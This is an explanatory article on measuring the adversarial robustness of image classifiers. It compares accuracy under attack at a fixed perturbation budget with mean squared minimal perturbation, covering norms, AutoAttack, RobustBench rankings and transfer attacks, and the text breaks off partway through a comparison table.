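# Accuracy under attack and mean squared perturbation as measures of adversarial robustness

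## Adversarial examples, perturbed datasets and the size of a perturbation

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, because a change too small for a person to notice can still change the model's answer. Researchers usually measure robustness in one of two ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Mean squared perturbation is the squared distance the attack had to move an input before the model erred, averaged over the inputs. Both numbers depend on what counts as an error, how one measures a change, and which model the attacker used to make the altered inputs.

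### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier f takes an input x and returns one label, f(x), from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of n numbers, or features: one per pixel in a greyscale picture, three per pixel (red, green and blue) in a colour one. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Given N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the clean accuracy is the share that the model gets right when nobody has altered anything:

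clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ that closely resembles the original input x and that the model misclassifies. The difference δ is the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Robustness scores mostly concern untargeted attacks, which are easier.

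Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give three ways to judge whether a model's answer on x′ is wrong: comparing it with the model's answer on x, with the true label of x′, or with the true label of x. These nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, but they differ on inputs that the model misclassified from the start. Accuracy counts answers against the original label, so comparison with the true label of x fits it best. Under that comparison, the minimal perturbation, meaning the smallest change that makes the model err, is zero for an input the model already misclassifies. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat such inputs the same way: if a classifier is right only 80% of the time,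 the easiest attack needs a change of 0 in the other 20% of cases. An evaluator who waits for the model's answer to change will instead record a positive distance for those inputs, even though the change can correct the answer. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that this can happen when a misclassified input is pushed across the nearest boundary.

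### Four ways to measure a change

A norm is a rule that turns the list of changes δ into a single size. Four norms are in common use. The table gives the size of two perturbations under each norm, using an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes each image as having 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, hence 3,072 features. The first perturbation changes only two features, by 0.3 and 0.4. The second changes every feature by about 0.009.

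| Norm | Rule | Two features change, by 0.3 and 0.4 | All 3,072 features change by 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed features | 2 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 27.7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length: square root of the summed squares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.009 |

The two perturbations have the same ℓ2 length, but on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, one changes a single feature by 102 levels and the other changes every feature by a little over two. An attacker who minimises ℓ0 therefore makes a few large changes, while one who minimises ℓ∞ makes many small ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations as going from sparse to increasingly dense as the norm goes from ℓ0 to ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner do not argue that any norm is best, and they say that none matches human judgements of similarity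 perfectly.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation that an attack may use on one input. A budget is meaningful only with a specified norm, since 0.5 is modest in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 but very large in ℓ∞. Attacks must normally also satisfy the box constraint, which keeps every feature of x + δ between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

For a given norm and budget, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Evaluators cannot try every perturbation, so they run attacks and measure the accuracy that remains. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark of defended models, explains that this accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss perturbations that cause errors.

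### Fixed budget or smallest change

An attacker wants to make the model badly wrong with a small perturbation, but these aims conflict. Cinà and colleagues classify attacks by how they balance the two aims.

A fixed-budget attack searches within a given budget ε for the perturbed input on which the model does worst. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the model's loss (its training penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to each feature, then moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Iterative versions take many small steps and clip the result back into the budget after each one. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, is the usual choice for benchmarks. The natural score for a fixed-budget attack is the share of inputs on which it succeeds at that ε.

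A minimum-norm attack searches for the misclassified point nearest to x, without a preset budget. Evaluators typically summarise the distances it finds by their mean or median. The distances hold more information than a success rate at one budget, which cannot be converted back into distances. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes that the model's accuracy at any budget ε can be computed from these distances, as the fraction of inputs whose distance exceeds ε.

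### Converting between units

Papers report ℓ2 length, mean squared change per feature, and the square root of that mean, sometimes under each other's names. For a single perturbation of n features the conversions are short:

mean square = ‖δ‖₂² / n

root mean square = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the mean square because they compare images of different resolutions, and raw ℓ2 lengths are not comparable across image sizes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 length of 0.5 gives a mean square of 0.25 / 3,072, about 0.00008, and a root mean square of about 0.009. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for large classifiers, the same root mean square corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 3.5. The length is seven times as large because the image has 49 times as many features.

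Between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 there is no exact conversion, only limits:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight brightness levels, permits an ℓ2 length of up to √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 on CIFAR-10. An attack reaches that limit by moving every feature the full distance, as the fast gradient sign method nearly does. The mean squared perturbation of such an attack is about (8/255)² ≈ 0.001, and it depends almost entirely on the budget, not the model. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is smaller than 1.74 but allows a change of 0.5 to a single feature, far outside the ℓ∞ budget, so neither budget contains the other.

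Pixel scale, terminology and averaging can each cause errors when comparing perturbation sizes. On a 0–255 scale, an ℓ2 length is 255 times larger than on a 0–1 scale and a mean square is 65,025 times larger, so a mean square of 0.00008 becomes about 5.3. Carlini and Wagner describe ℓ2 distance as "root-mean-square", though on CIFAR-10 the two differ by a factor of about 55. They also count ℓ0 in pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colours changed, so their largest possible ℓ0 on CIFAR-10 is 1,024 rather than 3,072. The conversions hold for each image but not for means over a dataset. If two images have root mean squares of 0.02 and 0.10, the average is 0.06, whose square is 0.0036, but the average of the two mean squares is 0.0052. Readers therefore cannot recover the mean squared perturbation from the average root mean square alone.

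### Regenerated and reused perturbed datasets

Running an attack on a whole test set produces a perturbed dataset, which contains the altered inputs, each paired with its original input and label. To compare several models, an evaluator can either run the attack separately on each model or run it on one model and test the others on the same altered inputs.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks (four architectures, four training or defence regimes, four resolutions and three datasets) and generated new adversarial examples for each network by searching for the smallest successful perturbation. This search normally requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can see the model's parameters and compute its gradients.

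Reusing a perturbed dataset requires only the answers of the model under test. It works because images that fool one classifier often fool another, a property called transferability. Researchers call the model that the attacker works on the surrogate and the model under test the victim or target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* is a large example of this approach, with 18 surrogates and a pool of 98 undefended and 92 defended models. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for robustness tests, supports reuse with an attack that only feeds the model a ready-made altered image for each original.

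A reused set is usually a weaker test than a regenerated one. If a reused image lies within the budget and fools the victim, a thorough search on the victim itself would have found that error or another one. With perfect attacks, accuracy on a regenerated set therefore can never exceed accuracy on a reused set at the same budget. It can be lower, because the victim may err at points where the surrogate does not, and a search on the surrogate may miss them.

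An attack can succeed far more often on the surrogate, the model used to compute it, than on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 images from an ImageNet-style set (ImageNet is a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes), using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. After ten steps of the iterative gradient sign method, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the images. VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassified 36.5%, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, misclassified 7.5%. The low figure for ViT does not show that it is robust, because the images were computed to fool ResNet-50. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns more generally that transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are,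 so a defence can look strong only because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's.

Real attacks are imperfect, however, so there are exceptions. With a single gradient step instead of ten, Wang and colleagues got an error rate of only 49.2% on ResNet-50, the model whose gradient they had used, but 54.6% on VGG-16. Another exception is gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to lead the search to misclassified points nearby. An attack regenerated on such a model may fail while images made on an ordinary surrogate succeed, because they don't depend on the masked gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends that evaluators of a defence run transfer attacks in addition to direct ones.

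A reused set of adversarial examples can also be a strong attack. In *DAmageNet*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) released 96,020 altered ImageNet images as a fixed benchmark and tested them on 15 pretrained networks that they report having no access to while making the images. Error rates ranged from 81.8% to 100%, against 4.8% to 22.5% on the unaltered versions. None of these networks was defended, and undefended networks also do very badly under direct attack, so the result shows that transferred examples can be highly effective, but not that they work better than generating new examples against each network. The paper is also unclear about the size of the perturbation, because it gives the average difference as a root mean square deviation of about 3.8 but labels the same figure an ℓ2 norm. If 3.8 is a root mean square on the 0–255 scale, it equals about 0.015 per feature on the 0–1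 scale; if it is an ℓ2 norm on the 0–1 scale for a 224 × 224 colour image, it equals about 0.010 per feature.

When the same perturbed images are reused to test several models, the models can be ranked by accuracy but not by mean squared perturbation, which is the same for all of them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of transfer between medical-imaging models across 3,500 configurations, computes perturbation size once per attack because it depends only on the clean and altered images. On a reused set, the mean squared perturbation therefore describes the attack and the surrogate model used to create the images. It measures a model's robustness only when the attacker searched for the smallest change that would fool that model.

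### The 2013 experiment

The practice of printing error and distance together goes back to the paper that introduced adversarial examples for deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked with MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, scaled to 0–1. For each image they looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that produced a chosen wrong label. They could not solve that problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss on the wrong label, and searched for the smallest weight that still gave a misclassification. This made theirs a minimum-norm attack, long before the term was common. They measured distortion as

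√( Σ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² / n ), with n = 784

which is the root mean square change per pixel, and they reported its average over the images. Multiplying by 28 gives the ℓ2 length.

They regenerated the images for six models and then tested each set on the other five, so one table covers both kinds of test. The last column below gives the error each set caused in one of the six, a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 200 units that made no errors on the clean training images.

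| Images made for | Clean test error | Average distortion | Error in the 200-200 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay (10⁻⁴) | 7.4% | 0.062 | 3.9% |
| Linear, medium weight decay (10⁻²) | 9.4% | 0.10 | 27.3% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay (1) | 20% | 0.14 | 47% |
| Sigmoid network, 100-100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 6.6% |
| Sigmoid network, 200-200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 100% |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 6.6% |
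| No model: Gaussian noise | – | 0.10 | 0% |

An average distortion of 0.058, an ℓ2 length of about 1.6, raised the 100-100 sigmoid network's error to 100%. The same images caused 6.6% error in the 200-200 network. Random Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice the size, caused no errors in either network. So the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, and the directions that cause errors are to a large extent specific to the model. The altered images had even less effect on the most heavily regularised linear model, which misclassified 21.1% of them, compared with 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

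Szegedy and colleagues trained that linear model with extremely high weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, to test whether adversarial examples would still exist. They did, but at a distortion of 0.14, the largest in the table. By distance alone, this is the most robust of the six models, yet it gets one in five clean test digits wrong, while the sigmoid networks miss fewer than one in fifty. Looking at the distances without the error rates would therefore be misleading.

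The images made for that model also transferred best, at 47%, and they were the largest. Szegedy and colleagues checked in a second experiment whether size was part of the explanation. They trained two networks of different shapes on the same half of the training data and a third on the other half, made minimal perturbations of the test images at a distortion of about 0.06, and then stretched those perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction. For images made on one of the networks, the error they caused in its differently shaped neighbour rose from 26.2% to 98%, and in the network trained on the other half of the data from 5.9% to 43%. Noise of 0.1 stayed below 3%. A minimal perturbation stops just past the surrogate's own boundary, so a slightly different boundary is often enough to miss it. A reused dataset built by a minimum-norm attack is for that reason a particularly lenient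 test. (The formula printed for the stretching is another unit trap. It divides by an ℓ2 norm, and if that norm were the Euclidean length, the distortion would shrink to about 0.004. The sums work only with the root mean square.)

### Two models, five inputs

In an invented example, two models, A and B, are tested on the same five inputs. We know the exact ℓ2 length of the minimal perturbation for each model and input, so there is no doubt about whether the attack was strong enough.

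| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Model B already misclassifies input 1, so the perturbation for that input is zero. To make model B misclassify input 5, an attacker must move the input five times as far as they would need to move any input to make model A misclassify it.

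## Counting correct answers at a fixed perturbation budget

If the attacker may move each input by at most 0.5 in ℓ2, model A gets all five inputs right whatever the attacker tries, while model B gets only input 5 right. Their robust accuracies are 100% and 20%. On one view, robustness is this share of inputs that a model still gets right under attack. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of defended and ordinary models, Bunzel (2026) says that papers on new defences normally report two numbers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

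The main argument for this view comes from security. Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier can often say roughly what an attacker would be able to do, and wants to know how often the model would still be correct, which is what the share of surviving inputs measures. This percentage means the same thing for any architecture or training method, so anyone can compare two models tested under the same threat. Every input also counts equally. Model B's input 5 would take an enormous perturbation to break, but it adds only 20 points to the score, so one very secure input cannot make up for four that fail.

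Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express the same idea as a risk, the probability that an adversarial example exists within distance ε of a randomly drawn input. Robust accuracy is one minus that risk if any answer other than the original label counts as an error.

### From a test set to a score

The measurement takes five steps.

1. The evaluator fixes the threat: a norm, a budget ε, and what the attacker knows about the model. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 and full access to the model.
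2. The model classifies the unaltered inputs. Those it gets wrong stay in the count as errors and need no attack.
3. The attack runs on the remaining inputs and returns one altered version x′ of each.
4. The evaluator checks that each x′ lies within the budget, that all its features are between 0 and 1, and that the model really does misclassify it. An altered input that fails any of these checks is not a success for the attacker.
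5. The evaluator counts the inputs that the model still gets right and divides by the size of the whole test set.

In symbols, with x′ᵢ = xᵢ wherever the attack found nothing valid:

accuracy under attack = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ]

The attack success rate leaves out the inputs that the model got wrong from the start:

attack success rate = (inputs right before the attack and wrong after it) / (inputs right before the attack)

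Clean accuracy links the two:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Model A has a clean accuracy of 100% and an attack success rate of 0%, so its accuracy under attack is also 100%. Model B has a clean accuracy of 80%. The attack breaks three of its four correct inputs, a success rate of 75%, so its accuracy under attack is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20%. Dividing the three successes by all five inputs would instead give a success rate of 60%, and also counting the original error as a success would give 80%.

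A model can have a low attack success rate and still classify few images correctly. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a success rate of 0%, because no perturbation can change its output, but its accuracy under attack on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 is only 10%. Real models show the same problem to a lesser degree. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a small five-layer network falls from 44.73% clean accuracy to 32.64% under attack, and a much larger WideResNet-28-10 falls from 89.69% to 59.53%. The success rates are 27.0% and 33.6%, so the small network looks better by this measure even though it classifies far fewer images correctly under attack.

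### Combining attacks input by input

No single attack finds every error, so evaluators run several. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first half of a test set, and another fools it on the second half. Each leaves an accuracy of 50%, and the average of the two is also 50%. But an attacker who has both can break every input, so the accuracy under the two together is 0%. An input should count as correct only if it survives all the attacks:

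accuracy under m attacks = (1/N) Σ minₖ 1[f(x′ᵢₖ) = yᵢ], with k running from 1 to m

where x′ᵢₖ is the version of input i that attack k produced. The minimum is 1 only if the model is right every time. This per-input worst case is never higher than the score under the strongest single attack, and adding a useless attack leaves it unchanged. An average, by contrast, goes up when the evaluator adds attacks that don't work. The *RobustBench* paper lists averaging over attacks among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

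Recent papers follow the same rule. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes an add-on defence, reports an "ensemble accuracy" that takes the worst of five predictions for each image, four under different attacks and one on the unaltered image. Including the unaltered image ensures that images the model misclassifies without any attack still count as errors.

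### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each new model. It runs four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. The attacks search in different ways, so one may succeed where another fails.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, the iterative form of the gradient sign method. In its ordinary form, someone must choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point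 it has found. It does the same if the best loss has not improved over a whole interval at an unchanged step size.

The two versions use different losses. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. Its weakness is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For example, a model might give four classes raw scores, or logits, of 10, 7, 4 and 2, which correspond to a probability of 95% for the first class. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 would not change any of its answers, but the probability would round to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so the attack would have no direction in which to move the input.

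The second version avoids this with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, here in its targeted form:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The numerator compares the score of the correct class, z_y, with the score of the wrong class the attack is targeting, z_t. The denominator uses the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. With the scores above and the second class as the target, the loss is −3/7, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The attack tries nine target classes in turn, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and the nine highest-scoring wrong classes on ImageNet.

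The third part, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. It also tries nine target classes, and it succeeds if the distance it finds is at most ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the model's scores, and keeps a change if it helps, for up to 5,000 queries. It can therefore find errors in models whose gradients are useless to the other three.

Croce and Hein report the accuracy that remains after each part alone and after all parts combined. The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 models, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The column of averages is added for comparison.

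| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | Average of the four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with extra unlabelled data | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 62.0% | 59.53% |
| Control of neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 52.4% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 47.0% | 29.35% |
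| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 43.0% | 18.50% |

The average is 2.5 points too high for the first model and 24.5 points too high for the last, so its error varies between models. No single attack is best on every model. FAB does best on the bilateral model but finds no errors in the k-winners model, where Square Attack does best. Even on the bilateral model, FAB misses 184 images that the other attacks break, or 1.84% of the 10,000-image test set.

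The level-set model has the confidence problem described above. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the model's accuracy. When Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant, which changed none of its answers, an ordinary gradient attack on the same loss became much more effective.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports an even larger gap for a face classifier with a privacy defence called MID. On 1,024 images at ε = 0.031, the classifier's accuracy is 88.8% under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of the two gradient attacks. No image survives all four attacks, so accuracy under the full ensemble is 0%, whereas the average of the four accuracies is about 27%.

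Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic defended models. Under AutoAttack, 48 had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest attack possible. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tries to improve on the choice of four attacks by having a program assemble the ensemble, using AutoAttack's parts as building blocks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the reference benchmark.

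### RobustBench and its leading models

That benchmark is RobustBench, which publishes a separate ranking for each combination of dataset and threat. The attacker has full access to the model. The project's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, one part after another, and each part attacks only the images that survived the earlier ones. This gives the per-input worst case without the cost of running all four attacks on every image. Bunzel's count from July 2026 covers four of the rankings:

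| Dataset | Budget | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Scores in different rows are not comparable. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR one, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes where CIFAR-10 has ten.

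RobustBench accepts only models that meet three conditions. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, which excludes defences that round the input to a few coarse levels. It must give the same answer every time it is given the same image, since otherwise it is unclear what "still correct" means. And it must not solve an optimisation problem before each answer, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation. According to the *RobustBench* paper, uncertified defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Evaluating them properly takes an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, and RobustBench's FAQ says such attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. The rankings therefore leave out some kinds of defence, including randomised ones.

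Adaptive attacks still matter. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack has less information than the gradient attacks, so it should find few errors that they missed. The k-winners model triggered this warning, and its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the maintainers restarted Square Attack 30 times. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit better attacks. It ranks models by the lowest accuracy that anyone has found, which it lists as "best known robust accuracy".

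In an April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, the top model is WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy is 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The standard 2018 model trained on adversarial examples has 44.04% accuracy under attack, and an ordinary undefended network has 0%. None of the 98 defended models in the ranking dates from later than 2024.

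The second-ranked model is the same WideResNet-94-16 with an added operation, MeanSparse, which filters the network's internal features after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, higher than the leader, but an attack adapted to the filter reduces that to 73.10%, lower than the same network without the filter. The same happened with a second CIFAR-10 network and with the CIFAR-100 leader, where MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy from 42.66% to 44.78% until an adapted attack reduced it to 42.25%. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy only and so names the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. Two sources can therefore rank different models first using the same data.

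For ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, chose four classifiers for their high accuracy under attack. The two from the RobustBench ranking score highest. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Swin-L, a transformer, reaches 62.3% and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, reaches 60.1%. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports a higher accuracy of 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. This is the developers' own figure, and it shows how much accuracy greater scale might add.

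Bunzel's main complaint is that these scores do not show how much robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifier in his comparison reaches 99.50% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, nearly six points more than the RobustBench leader. Across the 98 defended models, the average gap is 12 points, or 7.6 when he compares each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. Accuracy under attack includes errors on unaltered images, but it doesn't show how many of them an undefended model would have avoided.

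### Bounds from above and below

Attacks can miss errors, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Better attacks can lower this bound, as happened with MeanSparse, but never raise it.

Certification works from the other side. A certification method considers all the permitted perturbations at once and calculates how far they could possibly move the model's scores. If the correct class must stay on top, the input is certified as safe. The calculation is cautious, so it may fail to certify an input that no perturbation could in fact break. The share of certified inputs is therefore a lower bound:

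certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

For some models the bounds are close. The five-layer network with 32.64% accuracy under attack has a certified accuracy of 32.24%. Of 10,000 test images, it misclassified 5,527 before any attack and another 1,209 under attack. A further 3,224 were certified as safe, which leaves 40 in doubt. On MNIST, at a much larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein report another model with 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack.

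The five-layer network also shows the drawback, since it classifies fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certification tends to work well only on models trained for it. On other models, according to the *RobustBench* paper, the lower bound is often far too low to be useful, and calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable. RobustBench therefore focuses on upper bounds. Its leading model's score of 73.71% has no certified figure beside it and is best read as "at most 73.71%".

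### How many images the test used

Even a perfect attack would measure robust accuracy only on the images in the test. If these are a random sample of N images, a measured share p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a score of 68% on 1,000 images:

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) ≈ 0.029

A score of 68% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 71%. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks to 0.9 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many images, which takes a lot of computation when each image needs hundreds of attack steps. Croce and Hein used the full test sets for the smaller images but only 1,000 images for ImageNet.

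The two ImageNet scores that Reznik and colleagues give also come from 1,000 images. Swin-L's 62.3% has a margin of 3.0 points, and ConvNeXt-L's 60.1% lies inside it. The difference could still be real, because both models were tested on the same original images, so its margin depends on how often one model was right and the other wrong. If that happened on 100 images, the 2.2-point difference would have a margin of about 2.0, and Swin-L would be narrowly ahead. If it happened on 200, the margin would be about 2.8, and the difference could be due to chance. The number of such images can't be determined from the two accuracies alone. The same is true for the top two CIFAR-10 models, which are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images in 10,000.

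Even a score of zero has a margin of error. The face classifier got none of its 1,024 attacked images right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 0.3%. The margin hardly matters here, but it does in a close ranking, where two decimal places can suggest more precision than the sample supports.

Testing on more images reduces sampling error, which can make a model look better or worse than it is, but it doesn't correct the bias from a weak attack. An attack that misses errors always makes the model look better, so a weak attack on 10,000 images gives a precise overestimate of accuracy under attack.

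### Why 0.5 and not 0.6?

At ε = 0.5, an input whose nearest error lies at distance 0.49 counts as a failure and one at 0.51 counts as a success, though they hardly differ. An input at 3.0 counts the same as the one at 0.51. Model A's score depends entirely on the chosen budget, because all its inputs fail at 0.6. At a budget of 0.61, its score would drop from 100% to 0%, below model B's 20%.

One answer is that the budgets are not arbitrary. The *RobustBench* paper says that it relies on established thresholds, chosen so that the correct label should stay the same under any permitted change. This is a good reason not to use a very large budget, since a changed answer is hardly an error when the picture itself has changed. But it sets only an upper limit. If a change of 8/255 preserves the label, so does a change of 6/255, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one budget over the other.

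The stronger argument for a fixed budget is that a benchmark needs one agreed threat model, even if the exact number is partly a convention. If developers chose their own budgets, each could pick the one that made their model look best, and the results wouldn't be comparable. RobustBench even adds a note to entries that used 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. With a fixed budget, developers also know what to train for.

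That last advantage is also a drawback, because some developers have a different aim. One CIFAR-10 entry, MMA training, is designed to give each input as large a margin as that input allows, instead of using a single radius for all of them. It ranks 84th of the 98 defended models, with 41.44%. The *RobustBench* paper accepts that some entries have goals besides robustness at the fixed threshold and says that comparisons should take this into account. MMA training's low score at 8/255 doesn't measure how well it achieved what its developers wanted.

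The conventional budget of 8/255 is defensible for ranking defences, but it is a weaker guide for someone deploying a model, because a real attacker has no reason to stop there. Whoever deploys the model needs to choose a budget based on what an attacker can do, then count correct answers again at that budget.

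## Measuring how far inputs must move before the model errs

An evaluator can avoid choosing a perturbation budget by measuring how far an attacker has to move each input before the model errs. In *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) define a classifier's global robustness as the expected size of this minimal perturbation, separate from its error rate. In their toy example, a classifier must tell images of a vertical stripe from images of a horizontal one. Every pixel is also imperceptibly too bright in the vertical images and too dark in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that uses only brightness and a classifier that uses the stripe's direction can both reach 100% clean accuracy. An attacker can fool the first with a tiny change to every pixel but has to redraw the stripe to fool the second, so the second is more robust by this measure.

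Accuracy under attack has the same problem when two models both score close to 0% or close to 100%. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One had ordinary training, and the other also learned from randomly distorted and noisy images. Neither had trained on adversarial examples. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their accuracies were 0% and 1.4%. The average distances that the attacks needed were much further apart:

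| Norm | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3.66 | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.305 | 2.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0102 | 2.0 |

The budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is six times the first network's average ℓ∞ distance and three times the second's, so both err on almost every image. A smaller budget would have shown a difference between them, but to choose it the evaluator would have needed to know roughly how far away the errors were. Siedel and colleagues claim that distance is useful at least for comparing models with similar accuracy under attack. Distance doesn't help someone who expects an attacker with a budget of 8/255, because both networks are useless against that attacker.

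### From many distances to one number

Let dᵢ be the ℓ2 length of the minimal perturbation of input i. The mean squared perturbation over N inputs is

mean squared perturbation = (1/N) Σ dᵢ²

Many papers also divide by the number of features, n:

mean squared perturbation per feature = (1/(N·n)) Σ dᵢ²

In the example with two models and five inputs, every distance for model A is 0.6, so its mean squared perturbation is 0.36. Model B's is (0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 9)/5 = 1.828. If the inputs were CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 features, the values per feature would be about 0.00012 and 0.00060. Dividing by the number of features cannot change the ranking of two models on images of the same size.

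Squaring can change the ranking, and so can the point at which the evaluator averages:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 0.6 | 0.72 |
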